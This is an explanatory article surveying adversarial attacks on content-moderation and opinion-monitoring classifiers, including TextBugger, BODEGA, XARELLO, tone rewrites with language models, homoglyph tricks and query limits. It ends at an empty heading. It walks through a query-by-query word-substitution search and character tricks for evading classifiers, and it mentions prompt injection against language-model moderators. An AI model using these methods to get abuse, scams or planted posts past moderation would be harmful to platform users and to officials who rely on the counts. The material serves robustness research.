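# Adversarial attacks on classifiers that moderate content and monitor public opinion

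## How classifiers moderate posts and measure opinion, and who wants to fool them

A text classifier is a program that gives a text a label, such as "hateful" or "supports the proposal", usually with a score for how well the label fits. Social media platforms run classifiers over new posts to decide which ones to remove. Companies, agencies and governments also use classifiers to monitor opinion. They collect many public texts, label them automatically and report the totals as a measure of what people think.

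People who want these programs to give wrong results can create an adversarial example, a text altered so that the classifier mislabels it but human readers still understand it as intended. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reviews such attacks on programs that detect rumours, spam, hate speech, misinformation and sentiment. An attacker can also tamper with the data a classifier learns from, or submit large numbers of posts under false identities without interfering with the classifier itself.

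### One post on its way to removal

In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) drew on their experience at Facebook to describe how a large social network handles a post such as an insult aimed at another user. A classifier scores the post as it arrives, and the network compares the score with a threshold, the value at which it acts. If the score is very high, the network may remove the post at once. If the score is lower but still suspicious, the network sends the post to paid reviewers and can meanwhile rank it lower in feeds so that fewer people see it. Posts that users report also go to the reviewers. If several reviewers agree that the post breaks the rules, the network removes it, and the person who posted it can appeal. The network may recheck a post that passed at first if it draws many reactions.

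On some platforms, human reviewers now handle only a small part of this traffic. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. The 97.6% covers only posts the systems acted on, so it doesn't measure how many violating posts they missed.

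EU law makes some of these decisions individually visible. In the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* for a text posted on 18 May 2026, the platform declares that it used automated means both to detect the violation and to make its decision. In another Commission record, for a text posted two days earlier, the platform acted on a report and did not automate the decision.

The European Commission found that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures under the EU's Digital Services Act, and that platforms reversed 30% of those decisions. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate over all decisions is probably well below 30%. The Act also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the Commission's guidance.

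### One text on its way into a statistic

A text that criticises a government plan to change disability benefits may be one of thousands that an analyst collects through a keyword search or a consultation form. Filters drop duplicates, texts on other subjects and accounts that look automated. A classifier labels what remains, software counts the labels, and a minister or chief executive, who may never read the text itself, receives a chart with some commentary.

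The British government does much of this with Consult, a tool from its own technology team, the Incubator for AI. Consult lists the common themes in the responses to each consultation question, and the officials who run the consultation edit and approve the list. A large language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials open the original responses.

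Consult's results have already reached decision-makers. Horton (2025) reported in *Government-Built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that it grouped the more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review in about two hours. That review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. The sorting cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*. Departments currently join a waiting list, and the guidance page *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the full rollout across government.

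In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers who checked the same response agreed exactly in 65% of cases. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, and the reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. These figures probably overstate Consult's accuracy somewhat. Reviewers saw its answer before giving their own, and the median review took 19 seconds, so some of the agreement may come from people leaving ticked boxes alone. The Incubator also did not test responses written to mislead the model.

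Pinterest runs a system with a similar structure that measures rule-breaking content instead of opinions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each day the system draws a random sample, weighted towards content that many people saw or that looks risky, and a language model labels the sample under a written policy. The system then corrects for the weighting to estimate the share of all views that went to violating content, and alerts a member of staff if the figure moves too far in a week. It has run for over a year. Labelling is about 15 times faster than with human reviewers alone and costs less than a tenth as much.

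### Single posts and totals

Moderation acts on single posts, and monitoring acts on totals. Most of what an attacker has to do follows from this.

A drug seller succeeds by getting one advertisement past a moderation classifier, but misreading one response among 50,000 changes nothing that a minister would notice. The Incubator for AI likewise judged its own errors by their effect on the overall ranking of themes. It would worry if mistakes pushed the most common theme down to third place, but not if that theme stayed first with a count of 280 instead of 300. When the reviewers corrected Consult's labels, themes moved by half a place in the ranking on average, and only 4 of the 140 common themes moved by more than two places.

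An attacker who wants to shift a total needs either many texts or an error that consistently favors one side. They may not need to fool the classifier, because they can also plant posts, which a campaign produces and passes off as individuals' independent opinions. Planted posts add to the count only when the classifier labels them correctly, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would give a false picture of opinion if enough of its input came from such a campaign.

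### Three kinds of classifier

**Fine-tuned models.** Many descendants of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, still do this work. Developers train the model on a large body of general text, then on posts that people have labelled. The finished classifier is small and takes little compute to run. It learns the platform's rules only from the labelled posts, so a change of rules usually requires new examples, which take time to produce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred posts, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

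**Commercial scoring services** return a score for each text that a customer sends over the internet. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. It rates "toxicity" from 0 to 1, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that used or studied the service. It criticises researchers for choosing thresholds ad hoc, often without reporting them, and Jigsaw for retraining the model without a public record of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard test set with a later version, the number of texts above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%. A customer who tracked public anger with the service could have seen a similar drop with no change in what people wrote. Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset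 Announcement and Transition Period*. Other services continue, such as Hive's, which Bluesky uses for six of its nine main labels, including pornography and self-harm. Bluesky leaves the other three, rudeness, intolerance and threats, to human moderators.

**Large language models with a written policy.** In Meta's version, Liu and colleagues put an instruction, the policy and the post into a single prompt. The model gives its reasoning, a verdict and a probability that the post breaks the rules, which the system compares with a threshold. They gave the model extra training and tested it on three of Meta's own moderation tasks. Consult and Pinterest's system also rely on language models. A platform can change its rules by editing the prompt, but *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in a policy's wording can alter the decision on the same post. Because the post sits in the same prompt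 as the policy, its author can also try prompt injection, which means including text that the model takes for an instruction.

Few people in the field think that the prompt alone is enough. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and a sense of what a community values. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), the model handles easy cases and gives human moderators reasons to consider when they decide hard ones. An attacker can then target either the model's verdict or the judgement about which cases are hard.

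### Counting the mistakes

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, some of them with images, and labelled each by hand under Bluesky's rules. They found that 2.7% broke the rules. This true share is the prevalence. They then gave the same posts, with the written policy, to Google's model Gemini 3.5. The published rates work out at roughly these numbers:

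| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Within the rules | 15 | 958 | 973 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier catches, here 18 out of 27, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, here 15 out of 973, or about 1.5%. Acceptable posts are so much more common than violating ones that even this low rate makes 15 of the 33 flags, nearly half, mistaken.

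Bluesky's own moderation made no false alarms in this sample but caught only about three of the 27 violating posts, a recall of 12%. With so few violations, each post changes recall by almost four percentage points, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two systems is large. In a separate set of 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had not labeled, the researchers judged about 35% to be violations.

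Where a classifier returns a score, its operator can trade one error for the other. A lower threshold catches more of the 27 but also flags more of the 973. Halevy and colleagues advised platforms to favour recall and let human reviewers sort out the false alarms, which works as long as there are enough reviewers. Someone who wants to keep a post up only has to bring its score just below the threshold, and that score may still be fairly high.

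### What an attacker can find out

In a black-box attack, the attacker can see the classifier's answers but not its inner workings, and so must rely on rules of thumb or on repeatedly submitting texts to see how it answers. Each submission is called a query. In a white-box attack, as Alsmadi and colleagues define it, the attacker knows the model itself and can calculate which changes will do the most damage.

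Systems differ in how much they reveal to an attacker. A scoring service returns a number, so the attacker can see whether the last change helped even if the label stayed the same. A platform shows only its decision, and someone who keeps posting test versions may lose the account. Models with downloadable weights are the most exposed, because an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as they like. This matters more now that such models are nearly as good as closed ones. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.52 for Google's open model Gemma 4 and 0.60 for its closed model Gemini 3.5.

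People usually can't see how an opinion-monitoring system classified a single text. A person who responds to a consultation sees only the final report, months later, if at all. Consult is a partial exception because its code is public, so anyone can run it on their own texts.

Attackers also differ in which wrong label they need. Alsmadi and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims at one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. If the only labels are "violating" and "acceptable", each post has just one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same. The distinction matters in opinion monitoring, where changing "against" to "neutral" removes one critic from the count, and changing it to "in favour" also adds a supporter.

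### Who has a reason to try

An attacker may want to hide a post, to get someone else's post flagged, or to shift a total.

People who sell illegal goods or spread abuse want to hide their posts, and people banned from a platform want to return unnoticed. Halevy and colleagues observed that such users learn how a platform removes content and adjust their methods to avoid removal.

Advocacy campaigns want to shift totals, often by honest means. Real people who send in similarly worded responses still hold the opinion they express, but a campaign is dishonest if it invents respondents. During the consultation on disability benefits, people sent in responses through a campaign on an outside website, and the Incubator for AI evaluated those separately from the main set.

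Commercial rivals could gain from making a competitor look unpopular or from having its posts taken down. Clear cases are hard to find. Marketing Brew's *Will bots end social listening as we know it?* reported that automated accounts drove a disproportionate share of the backlash against Cracker Barrel's new look, which the American restaurant chain later dropped. The article did not identify who ran the accounts, but it described how such activity gets results when executives notice hostile posts and ask the marketing department for a response, whether or not the posts come from customers.

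States pursue all three aims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish progress reports on covert operations. The reports covered flooding critical conversations with other content and filing false complaints to trigger platforms' automated enforcement against dissidents. OpenAI matched some of these claims to real activity online but could not confirm others. It also found a private Chinese contractor, probably working for provincial governments, with plans for accounts that would evade platforms' detection systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts in Russia that covertly promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel.

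People who want to avoid surveillance also need to hide posts from a classifier. They may have a legitimate reason, and a classifier that is harder to fool can put them in more danger. The same Chinese user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes another user who wanted help planning a "probe" that would scan six large platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI could not verify that any Chinese government body had used it. In June, OpenAI (2026) reported more accounts that asked for help designing monitoring systems and for assessments of the "public opinion risk" of protests. The requests used terms typical of China's public security system.

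## Rewording a post until its label changes, and how success is scored

If a classifier flags a post, its author can reword it and try again, and a program can do the same much faster. The program changes a few words or letters, submits the new version, reads the classifier's score and repeats until the label changes. Researchers usually judge such programs by their attack success rate, the share of attempted alterations that change the label as the attacker wants. This rate can reach 100% even when most of the altered texts have lost their original meaning.

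### The search, step by step

Suppose a classifier f correctly gives a text x the label y. The attacker looks for a second text, x′, that meets two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y  and  S(x, x′) ≥ ε

S measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. The second condition makes the problem hard, because without it the attacker could simply submit a different post.

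A post usually has too many possible rewordings to check them all. If each word in a nine-word sentence has five possible substitutes, the sentence has 6⁹ versions, or about ten million. Most programs therefore search greedily. They rank the words by how much each affects the score, then work down the list, keeping the best substitute they find for each word before moving on to the next word.

Suppose a café sorts customers' comments with a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word and labels a comment a "complaint" if the total is 4.0 or more. A customer writes, "The soup was awful and the waiter was slow." If the weights for those words add up to 5.2, the classifier labels the comment a complaint.

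| Word | Weight | Total without the word |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| slow | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| waiter | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| soup | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| each of the other five | 0 | 5.2 |

The attacker can't see the weights, only the total for each text they submit. They submit the full sentence once, then nine more times with a different word left out each time, and find that "awful" affects the total most.

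In a list of related words, the attacker finds "splendid", "dreadful" and "poor" as substitutes, discards "splendid" because it reverses the meaning, and queries the other two. "Dreadful" has a weight of 2.9 and brings the total to 5.1. "Poor" has a weight of 1.9 and brings it to 4.1, so the comment is still labeled a complaint. The attacker keeps "poor" and moves on to "slow". "Prompt" also reverses the meaning, "sluggish" has the same weight as "slow" and leaves the total unchanged, and "tardy", with a weight of 0.6, lowers the total to 3.2. After 14 queries the label changes, and the comment now reads: "The soup was poor and the waiter was tardy."

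Any reader would still see a complaint, though a milder one. How much milder it may become depends on ε, which someone has to choose. In real classifiers, unlike the one in this example, the effect of a word also depends on the words around it. Leaving a word out gives only a rough idea of what replacing it will do, so a greedy search can miss a version that a fuller search would find.

### TextBugger and the commercial services of 2018

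*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) showed that this kind of search worked against commercial services. The program first classified each sentence separately, so that it could start with those that contributed most to the label. It then ranked the words in those sentences by leaving each one out, as in the café example. It tried five changes to each important word: adding a space, dropping a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a similar or neighbouring one, and substituting a related word. It kept whichever change lowered the score most.

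Misspellings worked because many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. A misspelt insult lost its effect on the score, but people could still read it.

The program changed the label of every film review it tried on Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services, 97% of them on IBM's and 70% on Google's. It altered between 1.2% and 8.6% of the words. On Perspective API, the toxicity service described earlier, it succeeded 60% of the time. Its success came mostly from ranking the words. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words at random instead, they fooled their own test models less than 3% of the time.

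Scores also moved in the attacker's direction when the label stayed the same. Failed attacks would therefore also skew the results of a company that monitors opinion by averaging sentiment scores instead of counting labels.

Li and colleagues then showed original and altered texts to 297 people online. These readers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones, and spotted only 30% of the errors the program had added. A spell-checker did better, cutting the attack's success rate from 60% to 36% on Perspective and from 100% to 21% on Amazon's service. The companies told the researchers that they would fix the problem in their next versions, so the original rates describe the services as they were in 2018 and are weak evidence about the current ones.

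### BODEGA, a common test

Other early studies each used different texts, classifiers and attacks, which made their results hard to compare. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a shared benchmark called BODEGA. It has four tasks, and in each one a classifier must decide whether a text is credible:

- **News:** whether an article comes from a heavily partisan outlet.
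- **Propaganda:** whether a sentence from a news article uses a propaganda technique, such as an appeal to emotion.
- **Fact checking:** whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a claim.
- **Rumours:** whether a Twitter thread began with a rumour.

The attacker gets about 400 texts for each task. In BODEGA's untargeted scenario, any change of label counts as a success, even if it corrects the classifier's mistake. The targeted scenario uses only non-credible texts that the classifier caught, and the attacker must get them labelled credible, as someone spreading propaganda would want to do. "Targeted" has a narrower meaning here than it did earlier.

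The attacker sees the classifier's score, knows the model's type and has its training data, but can't look inside the model. Przybyła and colleagues call this a grey-box attack. They count queries but don't limit them. They acknowledge that this setup is generous to the attacker, since platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. The attacker may also alter every part of a text, including other people's replies in a thread and the Wikipedia passages. A real attacker could post some of the replies or edit Wikipedia, but would rarely control all of the text.

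To score an altered text, BODEGA multiplies three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't, so its average is the attack success rate. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits between the two texts to the length of the longer one. In the café example, it takes ten edits to turn one 43-character sentence into the other, so character similarity is 1 − 10/43, or about 0.77. The BODEGA score is the product of these three numbers, so a failed attack scores 0 however similar the texts are. If the café attack succeeded and BLEURT gave the pair 0.8, the score would be 1 × 0.8 × 0.77, or about 0.61.

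The similarity terms can greatly change how an attack ranks. One of the eight attack programs, which paraphrased whole texts, changed the label on news articles 82% of the time, the second-highest success rate. But its BODEGA score was 0.00 because the paraphrases had almost nothing in common with the originals.

BERT-ATTACK, which uses the language model BERT to suggest words that fit the context, was the strongest program overall. In the untargeted scenario, it changed the label on 90% of news articles, with a BODEGA score of 0.56. Rumour threads were the hardest to attack, with a best score of 0.25. A thread contains many posts, each with its own hints about credibility, so an attacker usually has to change several posts.

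Attacks on longer texts needed far more queries. BERT-ATTACK used an average of 76 for a propaganda sentence and 153 for a fact-checking claim, but 860 for a rumour thread and 910 for a news article. A genetic algorithm, which recombined many versions of each text, needed about 2,600 queries per thread.

### Whether larger models were safer

Przybyła and colleagues attacked four classifiers. The smallest was a BiLSTM, an older type of network, with about a million parameters, which they trained from scratch. The other three were fine-tuned versions of BERT and of the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter models of Gemma, Google's open model. The table gives the score of the best attack on each classifier in the targeted scenario. A higher score means the classifier was easier to fool.

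| Classifier | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Of the four classifiers, the BiLSTM was the easiest to fool on every task, and BERT was the hardest on every task except news. On fact checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT, although Gemma was more accurate on unaltered texts. On news, the larger Gemma was by far the hardest to fool, and the best attack on it needed an average of 2,313 queries.

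Przybyła and colleagues suggested that smaller models may be a better choice where people try to evade the classifier. The table supports only the weaker claim that a larger model is not reliably safer. The researchers could not explain the pattern, and they tested what is now an earlier generation of models. All four classifiers learned from labelled examples, whereas Meta's moderation model and Consult's theme labelling work from a written policy, so the results don't show how easily rewording would fool those systems.

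### An attacker that learns

The programs described so far treat each text as a new problem, but a person who regularly evades moderation learns which wordings tend to get through. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduces XARELLO, which imitates this through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards.

XARELLO first trains on a few thousand texts, replacing one word or part of a word at each step. The reward is 1 if the label changes, and otherwise equals how far the score moved in the right direction. A neural network learns from these rewards to predict which replacement, in which position, will bring the highest reward. XARELLO then stops learning and uses the network on new texts.

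Against the BERT fact-checking classifier, XARELLO needed an average of 7.4 queries per text and changed the label 99.5% of the time. BERT-ATTACK needed 147 queries and succeeded 77% of the time. On long news articles, however, XARELLO succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with 97% for BERT-ATTACK. XARELLO could make only five changes per attempt during training, which is rarely enough to change the label of a long article, so it had few successes to learn from.

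The figure of 7.4 queries excludes those XARELLO used for practice. It went through about 3,200 texts 20 times, using between 5 and 25 queries per text on each pass, for a total of roughly 320,000 to 1.6 million. Since it then uses about 140 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK, an attacker would have to alter roughly 2,300 to 11,500 posts before the queries saved outnumbered those used for practice. If the platform updated its classifier before then, much of the effort could be wasted.

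Przybyła and colleagues read 67 of the altered propaganda sentences that had fooled BERT and found that XARELLO relied heavily on replacing parts of words. Some results were close enough to real words for a reader to miss the change, but others were ungrammatical.

### Changing the tone of a whole article

An attacker can skip the search and have a modern language model rewrite the whole text at once. In January 2026, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth tested fake-news detectors against this kind of attack in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They told a language model to rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone and keep the facts. The model received no output from the detectors, so the attack needed no trial queries.

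In the first test, they made real news sound negative and fake news sound positive. The table shows how this changed each detector's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 100) on political articles checked by the website PolitiFact. RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT. SheepDog is a detector trained to ignore the style of particular publishers. Llama and Qwen are general language models with no extra training for the task.

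| Detector | Original articles | Changed tone | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 | 21.5 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.7 | 67.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 58.4 | 53.3 | 5.2 |

The untrained language models' scores fell least, but they were lower to begin with. SheepDog still beat both models on the rewritten articles, even though its score dropped more. Judging by this test, an operator who chose a detector only because its score fell least would get a worse one.

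Tahmasebi and colleagues found that fake news passed as real much more often after a neutral rewrite than after a positive one, although they had expected a positive tone to make it look real. Llama correctly identified 22 of the fake PolitiFact articles in their original form. It labelled 10 of them as real after a neutral rewrite, but only 4 after a positive one and 2 after a negative one. In a larger set of celebrity gossip, 128 of 267 fake articles passed as real after a neutral rewrite, compared with 26 after a positive one and 34 after a negative one. This is likely because news agencies try to write neutrally and fake news is often not neutral, so the model's labels depend partly on tone.

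The attack succeeds only if the rewritten article still makes the same false claims. An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the factual content. The negative versions did worst, with seven of ten keeping it, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Ten articles are too few to show that neutral rewrites are reliable, since even if one in ten were faulty, a sample of ten would contain no faults about a third of the time. A neutral version may also persuade fewer readers, because fake news often relies on emotion, but the experiments did not measure this.

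### Successes that change the meaning

An attack can be scored as a success even when its edits make the original label wrong. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring altered texts, by BODEGA score, that BERT-ATTACK produced against the BiLSTM in each of four tasks. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. In one of these, BERT-ATTACK had changed the year in a true claim about a 1986 film to 1987. The classifier correctly labelled the altered claim as false, but the benchmark recorded a successful attack.

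A 2024 competition showed how much this can distort a ranking. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked classifiers on BODEGA's four tasks and a new one, COVID-19 misinformation. Each task had three classifiers: a BiLSTM, a BERT model, and a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained on altered texts and revealed only a week before the deadline. The official ranking used the average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of task and classifier.

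The organisers then took 100 successful alterations from each team's attack on the RoBERTa fact-checking classifier. One participant and one organiser judged whether each alteration had kept the meaning of the original, and a third person settled disagreements. In the table, the middle three columns cover only this classifier. The last column is the share of labels changed multiplied by the share of sampled alterations that kept the original meaning, which roughly estimates how often each attack changed the label without changing the meaning.

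| Team, in official order | Average BODEGA score | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | Meaning kept | Changed label and kept meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

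OpenFact and TextTrojaners, the top two teams in the official ranking, come last in the final column. OpenFact often changed times and places, and TextTrojaners chose replacement words that fit the context without considering the original word. SINAI and MMU_NLP mostly replaced individual characters, sometimes with look-alikes, which left the words readable.

BLEURT, the automatic measure of meaning, largely failed to capture this. It gave OpenFact's texts 0.82 and SINAI's 0.89, although people found that only 11% of OpenFact's texts had kept their meaning, compared with 99% of SINAI's. BLEURT rates a sentence as almost identical when only the year has changed, but the year may be the very detail that a fact-checker needs to verify.

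The organisers chose fact checking for this test because small changes do the most damage to meaning there. The top two teams would probably have done better on partisan news, where an article stays partisan after a few odd substitutions. The judges also disagreed fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed too much to show which of MMU_NLP and TurQUaz did better, but the gap between 11% and 99% is far too large to be explained by their disagreement.

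### Filtering 940,000 toxic examples

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon (2025, *TaeBench*) tried to remove failed alterations before anyone used them in a test. They ran 25 attack programs on toxic Wikipedia comments and tweets, using three classifiers of their own as targets. This produced 936,742 altered texts that the classifiers had labelled harmless. Some of these texts really were harmless, including one in which an attack had changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks".

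The researchers filtered the collection in four steps, and people checked a random sample of 200 texts at each stage.

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered texts | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After a grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After a check for natural wording | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
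| After a check for toxicity | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The filters kept only 28% of the texts, but the share of attacks that failed was probably much lower than 72%. About half of the original texts were duplicates, and people judged nearly nine in ten of the unfiltered texts to be still toxic. Going by the human ratings, the last filter removed about 137,000 texts, of which about 104,000 were probably still toxic. It kept a text only if two models agreed that the text was toxic, and one of those models was right only 76% of the time.

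This strictness makes sense for a test set, where a bad example does more harm than a missing one. Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the filtered texts to make them harder to fool. But the human ratings of the unfiltered texts are a better guide to how often attacks fail than the number of texts that survived filtering. Raters judged that about 11% of the unfiltered texts had lost their toxicity, far below the share of fact-checking claims that OpenFact's alterations spoiled. Whether a success is real depends heavily on the task, because an insult can survive many changes of wording that would make a factual claim false.

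### What readers notice

An altered text can keep its meaning and still look strange, which doesn't always matter to the attacker. An insult works as long as the victim understands it. But a fake review has to look as if an ordinary customer wrote it. A response to a government consultation also has to look natural, because officials who use Consult can open the submitted responses.

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) measures how suspicious altered texts look. The researchers took 603 sentences from film reviews and made four altered versions of each, using a different attack program for each version. People rated individual sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence without any computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it).

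| Text | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 2.05 | 17% |
| Synonyms, Alzantot's method | 2.23 | 21% |
| Synonyms, TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Typing errors, Pruthi's method | 2.55 | 30% |
| Words that BERT chose to fit the context, BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Altered sentences averaged 2.42 overall, which is still on the human side of the scale. Sentences altered by the two synonym methods scored close to the originals, and the difference just missed statistical significance. Raters often disagreed. Of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 received the same score from all three.

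Altered texts seemed easier to spot in two earlier studies, summarised by Tonni and colleagues, that asked people for a yes or no answer. In one, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, people thought a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. In the other, by Morris and colleagues, people sorted sentences correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difference from Tonni and colleagues' results may come from the form of the question. If every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, their readers suspected 71% of the altered sentences, but also 61% of the originals.

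The readers in the new study knew that a computer had altered some of the sentences. A moderator or official who reads hundreds of posts without such a warning would probably notice fewer of the changes. Human reviewers therefore can't reliably pick out reworded posts by their style, although they can still judge what a post means.

### What a query limit prevents

After the 2024 competition, Przybyła and colleagues named limited access to the classifier as the first barrier against these attacks. The teams had beaten earlier programs partly by sending more queries. TextTrojaners averaged 15,458 queries per rumour thread against the RoBERTa classifier. A platform that suspended accounts after twenty near-identical posts would stop that search almost immediately, as well as a typical BERT-ATTACK search on a single sentence.

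A platform can also hide the score and show only its decision, as most do. In the café example, the attacker would still learn that removing "awful" or "slow" changes the label. But the versions with "dreadful" and "poor" would both be labelled "complaint", so the attacker couldn't tell that "poor" had brought the total close to the threshold. Seven of the eight programs in BODEGA used the score to guide their search. The exception was the paraphraser that ruined the texts.

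Neither measure does much against an attacker who prepares the text in advance. Przybyła and colleagues argued in their XARELLO paper that altered texts work only on the classifier they were made for, but other experiments contradict this. Li and colleagues prepared texts on their own models and then sent them to commercial sentiment services, where between 15% and 40% changed the label. On Perspective, the range was 23% to 38%, compared with 60% when the program could query the service directly. A query limit therefore lowers the success rate but does not prevent the attack.

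Zhu and colleagues found the same with newer systems. They sent the filtered TaeBench texts to four moderation systems that had played no part in making them:

| System | Missed, Wikipedia comments | Missed, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 77% | 67% |
| Detoxify | 36% | 36% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22% | 36% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 9% | 7% |

The researchers call these figures attack success rates, but they include posts that a system would have missed even without alteration. The researchers report more misses on the altered Wikipedia comments than on the originals, so the alterations caused some of the misses. NeMo Guardrails had low figures, but it also wrongly flagged 60% of altered harmless comments and 50% of altered harmless tweets.

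The importance of a remaining 20% success rate depends on how much the attacker posts. An attacker with one post will probably fail, but one with 1,000 advertisements can expect about 200 to get through without any trial queries, if each has the same chance.

A query limit changes very little for opinion monitoring, because an attacker gets no output from the live system and has to prepare the texts elsewhere anyway. They could test as many versions as they like on a private copy of Consult, and the government would see only the final response.

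## Text that people can read and classifiers cannot

An attacker can also keep the words of a post and change only how they look on the screen. People can still read the message, but the classifier receives a list of numbers that software makes from the characters, and this list lacks much of the visual information that readers use.

### What happens to the word "garden"

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which come from a fixed list of words, parts of words and single characters. Each token has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. A common word such as "garden" usually has its own token, while "gardening" might be split into "garden" and "ing". During training, the model learns which tokens tend to occur together, so it connects "garden" with flowers and lawns.

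A Cyrillic letter looks the same as the Latin "a", but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, treats the two as different letters. If someone swaps the Cyrillic letter into "garden", the tokeniser no longer finds the word in its vocabulary and splits it into fragments, which give the model much less information. *Data interference* (2025) describes such look-alikes as a source of errors in collections of texts. A keyword search for "garden" would also miss the altered word, so an opinion-monitoring system might never collect the post.

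Someone could also draw "garden" in asterisks, with each letter five lines tall. People can still read the word, but the tokeniser processes the text line by line, so the model receives runs of asterisks and spaces in which each letter is split across five places.

Text can lose its bold type and other emphasis before it reaches a classifier. For example, a long hotel review might have the words "meet", "in", "the" and "garden" in bold, several lines apart. A reader can join them into a message, but if the platform sends only the characters, the classifier cannot distinguish those four words from the rest of the review.

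### Words drawn as pictures

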